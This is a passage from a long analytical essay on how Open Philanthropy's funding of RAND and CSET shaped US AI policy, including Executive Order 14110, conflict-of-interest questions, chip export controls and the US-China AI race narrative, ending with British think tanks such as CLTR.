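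Before joining the Biden White House, Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. In September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the AI company's directors. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Bordelon that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake.

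Anthropic has since said that Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was a trustee for only about three months, but during that time RAND staff were helping the White House write rules that would apply to Anthropic. A trustee who owns no shares has no personal profit motive but may still want the company to succeed.

Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the AI gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's four-member board when Bordelon's report came out. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial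 interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy is also connected to RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading work on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a bill to license AI developers. According to Cruz, Matheny later sat on Horizon's board.

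A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, but Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the program pursues no policy goals, does not send fellows to particular offices and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. His last claim is weakened a little by an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also asked for ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

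These ties could mislead an official even if everyone involved is sincere. A senator might hear the same warning from a RAND witness, a CSET witness and a fellow in the senator's own office, and treat it as three independent opinions. But if one funder supports all three, it may have chosen them partly because they already shared its concerns, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Disclosing the funding would help, because the senator could at least ask someone the funder doesn't support.

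### From a licensing proposal to an executive order

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott was promoting a plan for Congress to license advanced AI. Bordelon describes Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, as a well-known effective altruist. On April 19, Alstott emailed the proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by eBay's founder. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it.

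Alstott told the recipients that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday later confirmed the email and said that the document was not final. The staffers received a RAND scientist's proposal without the peer review that gives RAND's reports much of their authority, and the public could not see it, though people often circulate unfinished proposals privately.

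On September 19, Alstott testified about AI and national security to a Senate subcommittee. He was by then director of the RAND center that later received the $6 million gift and Tallinn's donation. Senator Mitt Romney responded that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny also recommended licensing, to a House committee and in *The Washington Post*.

Bordelon's first report appeared on October 13. At an all-staff meeting that month, one employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity, according to CryptoRank, a news site that summarized a later Politico report. Most RAND researchers do not work on AGI, so they had little to gain from the gifts, but they would suffer if federal clients began to doubt RAND's neutrality.

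On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards and required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The order did not include the licensing requirement that Alstott had proposed in April.

Bordelon published a second report in mid-December. Its summary, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a newsletter about the investigation, described a wave of concern inside RAND. The record includes one employee's question but does not show how many colleagues agreed.

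RAND did not deny that its staff had helped with the executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported Hiday's statement that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. The disagreement was about how much the staff had contributed. According to Cruz's later summary of the Politico report, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND's spokesman described their contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

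Defense research centers ordinarily help draft policy. The objection to RAND's role is that it may have brought its own agenda. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, reports that one AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself instead of helping officials with their own priorities. This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because a White House that asks experts for ideas wants them to make proposals. The drafts and accompanying emails would show who first proposed each provision, but RAND and the White House have not published them.

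Other outlets soon repeated the story in stronger terms. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, for instance, described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND. These articles add little evidence because they rely on the same Politico report.

### Senator Cruz's letter

On September 13, 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's part in the executive order, the names of everyone at RAND who had advised on it, and a list of federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021, all by September 27. Neither Cruz nor RAND appears to have published an answer, and Cruz could not compel one as a member of the minority.

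Cruz's best evidence was that, by his comparison, the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023. This doesn't prove that RAND was the source, since others were also asking for safety tests and reporting. But RAND admitted that its staff took part, and the two facts together make it quite likely that RAND substantially influenced Section 4.

The letter is weaker on other points. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Moskovitz and Tuna fund it and neither company runs it. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust nine months after Matheny left it. He also presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech, but the requirements he listed were about standards, training records and safety tests.

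A year later, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* described Matheny as a leader of effective altruism and a possible obstacle to President Trump's AI policy. RAND told Fox that Matheny had played no role in writing the order. That may be true, but RAND staff did help with the order, and the statement does not answer Cruz's question about what they did. Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025.

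### Did the money change RAND's findings?

Neither Bordelon's October report nor Cruz's letter describes a case in which a donor asked RAND to change a finding. Hiday said that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes" and that the gifts did not affect its recommendations about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticizes the network but cautions that Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his opinions.

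The timing of Alstott's proposal also makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy bought his conclusions. By April 19, 2023, about 40 staffers had received a detailed plan. RAND could hardly have received a gift that month, used it to hire people and produced the plan in less than three weeks. It is more likely that Alstott and the funder already agreed.

RAND's January 2024 study of biological attacks is a more direct test of the charge. It found no significant benefit from chatbots, only months after Open Philanthropy had given RAND at least $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy apparently did not punish RAND for the result, since the biosecurity gift grew from $14 million to $16.5 million after the study came out.

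One such result should change a skeptic's mind only somewhat. Suppose an independent center would publish an unwelcome result nine times out of ten, and a center that wanted to please its donors only three times out of ten. Someone who first thought RAND equally likely to be either should then put the chance that it is independent at 75 percent. These numbers are invented, and there are two reasons to lower the final estimate. The study was too small to rule out a real effect, so the result did not threaten future funding. It also appeared a month after Politico's second report, when RAND had more reason than usual to show its independence.

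Self-censorship would be harder to detect than a direct request from a donor. Without being asked, a researcher who hopes for another year of funding might overstate a weak result or leave it unpublished. RAND could reduce this suspicion by publishing its plans for gift-funded studies before they begin and listing any that it starts but never releases. It could also have researchers without philanthropic funding repeat a few of the gift-funded studies. If the gift-funded researchers regularly found greater danger than the others did, the guidelines would not be working.

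### Did donors choose the topics?

This charge is largely true, and RAND almost concedes it in describing how it chooses topics. Open Philanthropy categorized most of its gifts to RAND under the risks of advanced AI, and RAND then set up training, research funds and centers to study closely related questions. Hiday's guarantee covers "analysis or outcomes" but not the choice of subject.

Matheny's discretion weakens the donor's control but does not remove it. If a donor gives money to a university president known to love opera, and the president freely chooses to build an opera house, the donor could have foreseen that choice and has still influenced what the university does.

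Influence over topics is not necessarily improper. The Pentagon also chooses topics for RAND's defense institute, with far more money, and few people consider that a scandal. In Vermont, because of a donor's money, RAND rather than a cheaper researcher studied a question the state had already asked. The AI gifts are different because they often funded research that no official had asked for. That can help if officials have overlooked a real danger, but nobody elected Moskovitz to set the government's research agenda, whereas voters have at least some control over the people who run the Pentagon.

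Levine replied that Open Philanthropy also funds "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". This makes the network less uniform than its critics suggest, but a funder that supports some dissenters can still greatly increase the amount of work on its preferred subject.

RAND could show how much the gifts changed its research by publishing a list of its AI studies since 2022, with each one's proposer, funding source and date. A list of rejected proposals would be even more useful. If RAND turned down good proposals on AI in policing or hiring while it had discretionary money, donors' interests would be a plausible explanation. If nobody proposed such studies, the more likely explanation would be RAND's choice of staff, some of whom it hired through training programs funded by the same donor.

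### Did fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's focus on speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly. "There's a sense that we get one shot," he said. If he is right, the time Congress spends on extinction risk leaves less for other harms.

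Hiday replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. This is a good answer about RAND, because a gift for AGI research adds to its budget and doesn't have to take money from other work, but it is weaker about Congress, where a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

The executive order is evidence that attention to frontier models did not crowd out other issues, at least in the White House. Section 4 dealt with powerful models, but other sections covered civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. Officials who took RAND's advice on frontier models also addressed the issues that Raji and Venkatasubramanian cared about.

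RAND has also kept working on present harms. In April 2024, it published a paper by Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra about generative AI and false information, which recommended that Congress consider lasting legislation. Cruz objected to that paper and to RAND's work on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, while other critics feared that RAND would neglect this kind of work.

Influence on Congress is harder to judge. Counting hearings, witnesses and bills on each subject before and after 2023 would show whether attention to bias or privacy fell as attention to catastrophic risk rose. It would not show why, because ChatGPT became very popular in the same period and made Congress more interested in AI generally. Comparing similar offices with and without Horizon fellows would be better, though senators who already worried about catastrophic risk may have been more likely to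 take a fellow.

### Did the work serve AI companies?

Critics who make this charge usually start with licensing. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Levine argued that the rules would instead impose costs on large companies and leave smaller developers alone, because they would apply only to frontier models.

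Levine and Raji could both be right about different companies. If a license required RAND's third security level, which calls for at least two dozen security staff, those staff would make up about a quarter of the workforce at a company with 100 employees but only 5 percent at one with 480. A small company below the licensing threshold would pay nothing, as Levine said. But if it later tried to build a frontier model, it would face a much heavier burden than an established rival, as Raji feared. The effect on competition therefore depends on where the threshold is set and how steeply the requirements rise above it.

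The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners". RAND's support for licensing matched Altman's position rather than Clark's, even though Matheny, its president, was about to become a trustee of Anthropic. This makes the claim that RAND was simply serving Anthropic less convincing, though Matheny may still have had a conflict of interest.

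RAND's other work doesn't clearly favor the companies either. Meeting its security levels would take them years of expensive and inconvenient work. But people who read that frontier models need protection from foreign spies may conclude that the companies are national assets, which could help the companies win government support.

RAND also depends on AI companies for access. The Audacious Project's *Canary* reports that RAND and METR have evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes both organizations as independent of political and commercial pressure. But testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer could become less helpful after an embarrassing result. RAND's *Canary* presents this testing as a way to understand risks before release, so the project can do its most important work only while companies give it access. Philanthropic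 funding reduces this problem, since RAND does not also need the companies' money.

The charge would be much stronger with evidence that RAND softened a recommendation after a company objected, or that companies saw and edited RAND's drafts before the White House saw them. The records Cruz requested might contain such evidence. RAND could weaken the charge by releasing them.

### The attacks on effective altruism in 2025 and 2026

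Under President Trump, the accusation against AI safety advocates changed from serving the industry to holding it back. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, claimed that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against the technology. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). The poll does not establish what caused this gap, because the two countries also differ in media, politics and recent economic growth. As a technology investor, Sacks also has an interest in the dispute.

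In September 2026, after leading figures in the AI industry called for slower development, the attacks became official messaging. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and that Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

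None of these statements names RAND, and neither does Scribner's account of the campaign. Sacks's phrase is broad enough to include RAND, and Fox News had singled out Matheny a year earlier, but the officials aimed their September attacks at a movement and at AI leaders. The Pentagon also continued to hire RAND, and that summer it had given RAND's defense institute a very large research order. Matheny was still RAND's president when RAND (2026) announced new trustees in April.

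Two articles that autumn made nearly opposite accusations about the wider movement. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, described a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits that had planned to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Each description could fit some people in the movement, but a critic of RAND has to specify which of these goals its donors supposedly used it to advance, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

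The hostility is a practical problem for RAND whether or not the charges are true. Federal agencies still provide most of its revenue, and the official who attacked effective altruism on Fox News runs research and engineering at the Pentagon. An analyst who presents a gift-funded report on loss of control over AI to the Pentagon may now have to explain who paid for it before anyone discusses its findings.

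## Whether funding CSET strengthened the story of a US-China AI race

Critics of Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argue that money meant to make AI safer helped persuade officials in Washington that the US was in a race with China, making a real danger worse. This differs from the main complaint about its grants to RAND, which is that they drew officials' attention to speculative dangers.

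CSET advises officials on technology and national security, focusing on AI, chips and biotechnology. It is part of a university, but its researchers don't hold tenure-track posts or write mainly for academic journals. It employs data scientists and its own Chinese-language translators, so it can answer questions about China using contracts and government documents that few people in Washington could read.

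### The grants and the hopes behind them

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019, its largest grant up to then. Its stated reasons count against the view that it wanted a race. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It feared that "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make accidents and arms races much more likely, and hoped that better advice would make officials more careful.

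The founding staff suited this aim, but they also knew a lot about China. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been a senior China specialist at the CIA. One of CSET's first goals was to assess technology in countries that interested American policymakers, so the funder must have expected substantial work on China.

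Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* lists $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million that August, bringing the total to almost $102 million. CSET put its 2021 increase at $42 million, the figure most critics quote. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, CSET's founding director, left. He moved to the White House in early 2021, and the $38.9 million grant came a few months later. By then Open Philanthropy could judge CSET by more than 120 reports.

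CSET has since found other donors. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3 million in 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*). Open Philanthropy is still the only donor above $10 million in CSET's *Funding Policy*, but CSET (2026) does not name it among its 2025 donors. Google's charity and Craig Falls, an individual, gave the most that year.

### What the critics allege

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) makes the charge most sharply. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to the article, these controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, whose members and alumni had argued for using exports to hold back Chinese AI.

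Some people in the effective altruism movement agree. In the online discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote that someone who wanted to prevent an arms race "couldn't pick a worse policy" than export controls. Another recalled that colleagues had celebrated the controls as a great success. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation makes the opposite accusation, that effective altruists would let China win.

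The charge holds only if CSET's work treated AI mainly as a competition with China, officials used that work and acted differently because of it, and their actions made the race faster or more dangerous. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### What CSET published about China, talent and accidents

A good part of CSET's early work argued against alarm. In a 2019 study, its researchers Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, far less than the tens of billions that some Americans feared. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), Toner called talk of an AI arms race premature. She had just testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to look for risks in dealings with China. Her main message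 was that AI is a broad set of methods, mostly published openly, and that officials would make mistakes if they treated it as a "widget" to lock inside America's borders. She suggested testing statements about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and checking whether they still made sense.

The commission was apparently not convinced for long. In 2024 it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

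CSET also worked on safety. In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Arnold and Toner explained how AI systems can fail without an attacker, for instance when conditions change or designers specify the wrong goal. They recommended sharing information about accidents, funding safety research and working with other countries. A series of short papers that year explained basic AI safety concepts to policymakers.

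In 2023 Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans were overestimating China's AI. They wrote that Chinese language models were weaker than they looked, so regulating American companies would not give China the lead. This directly answered the most common use of the race story in Washington, which was to argue against such regulation.

Still, much of this work, including CSET's early research on immigration, used the language of competition even when its advice was mild. According to Toner, officials used to think that skilled immigrants helped the economy but could only harm national security, because they might leak secrets. CSET's researchers replied that America has far fewer workers to draw on than China or India, so attracting foreign talent is a huge advantage. This is a sensible case for open borders in science, but an official who accepts it also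 accepts that the purpose of AI policy is to stay ahead.

The same is true of a 2025 article in which three CSET analysts opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, partly because, they argued, it would hurt American innovation and national security. An argument based on consumer protection might have persuaded fewer members of Congress, but arguing from innovation and national security also brought in the idea of a US-China race.

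China has become more prominent in CSET's output. Its report on 2025 leads with an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by China's military. CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at an autumn conference titled "China's AI Leap". In the same report, CSET also describes a closed workshop on automating AI research, a central concern of AI safety researchers, and promises more work on frontier AI.

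CSET's analysts also disagree with one another. Its Peer Watch team, which follows foreign technology, reports that China is "aggressively pursuing" AGI by several routes. Toner has said she sees little sign that China's leaders believe AGI is close. CSET would hardly have published both views if it held a single position on the race. A full count of its reports by subject and conclusion would be a better test of balance than any selection of titles, but no critic seems to have made one.

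### From chip research to the October 2022 controls

CSET's influence is easiest to trace in chip policy. In 2019 its researchers looked at the inputs to AI progress, including talent, data and computing power, and asked what China would do if America and its allies refused to sell it a given product. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner gave the example of light bulbs. If one country won't sell them, the buyer goes to another seller, and the ban hurts only the country that imposed it. An export control works only at a chokepoint, where there are very few suppliers and a new one would take years to appear.

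The machines that make advanced chips passed this test. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and transporting each one takes several jumbo jets. Without them, China would find it much harder to build an advanced chip industry and would keep depending on American chips.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines in its 2021 report. The commission cited CSET's research, and Jason Matheny was one of its commissioners while he ran CSET. Because he could argue for the controls in person, it is hard to say how much the research itself contributed.

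After President Biden took office, several people besides Matheny moved from CSET to the White House. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, worked on technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, another former fellow, became an adviser on technology. Saif Khan, who had written many of CSET's chip studies, joined the National Security Council staff.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* later reconstructed the decision. Over breakfast, Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than his department did. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the policy through. Estevez has since joined CSET's advisory board.

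The White House was therefore the more ambitious side, and former CSET staff were among its leading advocates. But they may have held the same views before joining CSET. Matheny came to CSET from intelligence work, and Open Philanthropy funded the center largely because officials trusted him. CSET probably helped the group work together and gave them technical research to use, but it is less likely to have caused their concern about China.

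The controls on AI chips became the most controversial, but Toner says CSET's research focused on chipmaking machines. She also says that controls on chips involve harder tradeoffs. As CSET's current director, she has some reason to distance it from a disputed policy, and CSET still boasts of an early paper on why AI chips matter. But its researchers did question the wider policy in public. A month after the controls, Schneider (2022) interviewed two CSET fellows, Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang, about their paper on whether the government's goals for export controls were clear.

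Toner thinks they never became clear. In the 2025 interview, she described three goals that officials have given at different times.

| Goal | Do controls on AI chips serve it? |
|---|---|
| Weaken China's military and limit human rights abuses | Poorly; drones carry much smaller chips, and surveillance needs no giant data center |
| Stop China from building the most advanced AI | Fairly well; this takes large numbers of the best chips |
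| Win a larger share of the world market for American chips | No; this goal favors selling chips to China |

Only the second resembles what an AI safety funder might want, and even it treats Chinese AI, rather than advanced AI in general, as the main danger.

### Sponsors with more money than CSET

The story of a US-China AI race is older than CSET. In 2017 the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a consulting company and the Washington think tank CSIS soon described a contest at least as important as the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that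 restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

Defense companies had an even more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Technology investors later cited China in opposing safety rules. The investment company Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that claimed a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

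CSET had a respected name and technical knowledge, but these companies had advertising, lobbyists and a financial reason to repeat the message for years. Events helped them too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Washington would very probably have talked about a race with China even if CSET had never opened.

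Some controls would probably have come without CSET. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the export license lapsed in 2019, before CSET published its main chip studies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. A president whose advisers held this view would have looked for chokepoints even if no report had identified them.

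But CSET may well have affected when the controls came and how well officials targeted them. A less informed government could have restricted products that China could easily buy elsewhere, or taken two more years to restrict the lithography machines. This is the strongest causal claim the evidence supports, and it is substantial for a three-year-old think tank.

### The scholarly case against the race story

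In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in a paper against describing AI development as a race. In a real race, they argued, developers may cut corners on safety and governments may come closer to war. But talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes each government suspicious of the other and can start one. They wanted researchers to present AI instead as a shared project that benefits everyone.

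Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, when he called the story of a US-China race to AGI that will give the winner lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Transformer*'s article, which draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, sets out the evidence. China's main AI plan, AI+, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into industry. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has not gathered its computing power into one national project, as a government in a hurry to build AGI probably would. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan finds that Chinese developers are competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

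The evidence about Chinese government plans is fairly strong, but companies could race without instructions from Beijing, and leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Export controls have also left China with fewer advanced chips, so its emphasis on efficiency may be partly a response to that shortage and not only a preference. By October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), which makes the two countries close competitors whatever their governments intended.

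Toner's position is more moderate. In Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview, she accepts that the countries are competing but doubts that "race" is the right word, because a race has a finish line and coming second is worthless. AI development would have a finish line if the first AI able to improve itself gained a permanent lead. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, a country six months behind loses some money and influence but can keep competing. Officials who wrongly assume a finish line will accept risks that aren't justified in a long competition.

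The race story has done visible harm in at least one case. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this opening made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But the plan came from an administration that had rejected much of the Biden approach, so it is poor evidence that CSET strengthened the race story.

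*Transformer* discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, under its new name. So Open Philanthropy, which paid for CSET's chip research, has also helped pay for one of the more thorough attacks on the story of a US-China AI race.

### Did the chip controls buy time for safety?

People who support both chip controls and AI safety usually argue that a company is less willing to run long safety tests when it fears an immediate Chinese breakthrough. If controls slow China down, they reason, American developers can spend longer on testing without falling behind.

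If controls account for three months of Sullivan's six-month lead, American companies could spend three extra months making their models safe and still be as far ahead as they would have been without controls. If they spend those months on stronger models instead, the controls will have increased their advantage over China without improving safety.

The first half of the argument has reasonable support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with those of the Cold War and is doubtful about them overall, but it cites observers who report that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and able to produce only a limited number of usable chips. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, also attributes China's lag in chipmaking largely to the controls on machines. But Gina Raimondo, who was Biden's commerce secretary when the controls took effect, called trying to hold China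 back "a fool's errand" and the controls mere "speed bumps". Slowing China could still be worthwhile if the aim is only to gain time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* accepts that aim but warns that controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI.

There is much less evidence that anyone used the time for safety. The chip controls did not require American companies to test more or train more slowly. Sullivan said in 2026 that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety, but in 2022 he had asked for the largest possible lead, and someone who wants that will not willingly give it up. Theft could also quickly erase the gain, and Toner says America is not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. A safety argument for the controls therefore also depends on RAND's security levels, or something like them, being effective.

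Policy has since moved the other way, with the Trump administration deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, partly in the hope that Chinese companies would keep using American designs. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without weakening Beijing's drive to replace foreign chips. If this is right, the United States is giving up some of the time it gained and getting little in return.

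Critics reply that the controls sped China up by giving it a reason to build its own chips. FDD (2025), from a Washington think tank that favors controls, answers that Beijing has been investing heavily in its chip industry since 2014. Toner likewise says that by 2015 China already expected America to cut it off, and that the action against ZTE and Huawei confirmed this. She thinks the controls on machines changed Chinese policy little, but is less sure about the controls on chips. This is persuasive about where China's drive came from, but the controls may still have made China work harder, even if it expected them.

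The effect on diplomacy is also uncertain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the rivalry for holding up an international framework for AI safety. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent officials who specialized in handling Americans and knew little about AI. Export controls may have made Beijing less interested in talks, but Toner also points to a much older distrust, stemming in part from a 2015 agreement on commercial spying that China is widely thought to have broken within months. By November 2026 the two presidents were preparing to continue a dialogue on AI in Shenzhen, so the controls evidently did not make talks impossible.

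### The parts of the charge that survive

The story of a US-China AI race was already popular and had richer sponsors, so Open Philanthropy's money did not create it. The case that the money contributed to chip controls is much stronger. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of CSET, CSET researchers identified the chokepoints, and several CSET alumni then helped turn the idea into policy. Open Philanthropy therefore probably helped bring about a more effective attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

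It is still unclear whether that attempt made AI more dangerous. In a model like Root's, in which each side sabotages the other for advantage, export controls look like an early step in the wrong direction. But slowing a competitor can reduce the pressure to hurry, if the leader is willing to use the extra time. The controls gave companies that time, but neither the Biden administration nor Congress required them to use it.

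Open Philanthropy can fairly be criticized for not planning for this. In its 2019 explanation of the grant, it warned about arms races and listed premature regulation of AI as a risk, but it did not list the possibility that CSET would feed an arms race. A safety funder that pays for research on a rival's weak points should expect officials to exploit them, and should put at least as much effort into what the leading country does with its lead. CSET's papers on accidents were a start, but none had an effect on policy comparable to that of its chip research. Officials who wanted to compete with China could act on the chip studies at once, using export powers the Commerce Department already had, while no agency had similar powers to make an American company slow down.

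## British intermediaries: RUSI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others

The British government has its own experts on frontier models, so it relies less on outside centers for technical work than the US Air Force did in Wohlstetter's time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organization inside a government department. The minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that it has more than 100 technical specialists. They test the most capable models, some of them before public release. British think tanks therefore concentrate on laws, emergency plans and how government is organized.

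They also work close to the people they advise. Parliament and the main ministries are within a short walk of one another in London, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has its office among them. But Britain has no FFRDC system to give a think tank a long-term sponsor or special access to official data.

AISI has expertise but little authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Most of those companies are American or Chinese. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and Washington to "retain access" to unreleased models, which suggests that it could have lost this access. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were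 struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. British officials can't order companies to do much about frontier models, and CLTR has spent several years asking for that to change.

### A think tank for extreme risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says its purpose is to counter officials' habit of putting urgent problems ahead of important ones. It says it draws on academic work on existential risk, companies' risk management methods, and some of the ideas of effective altruism. Its chief executive, Angus Mercer, previously headed external affairs at Britain's international development department, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

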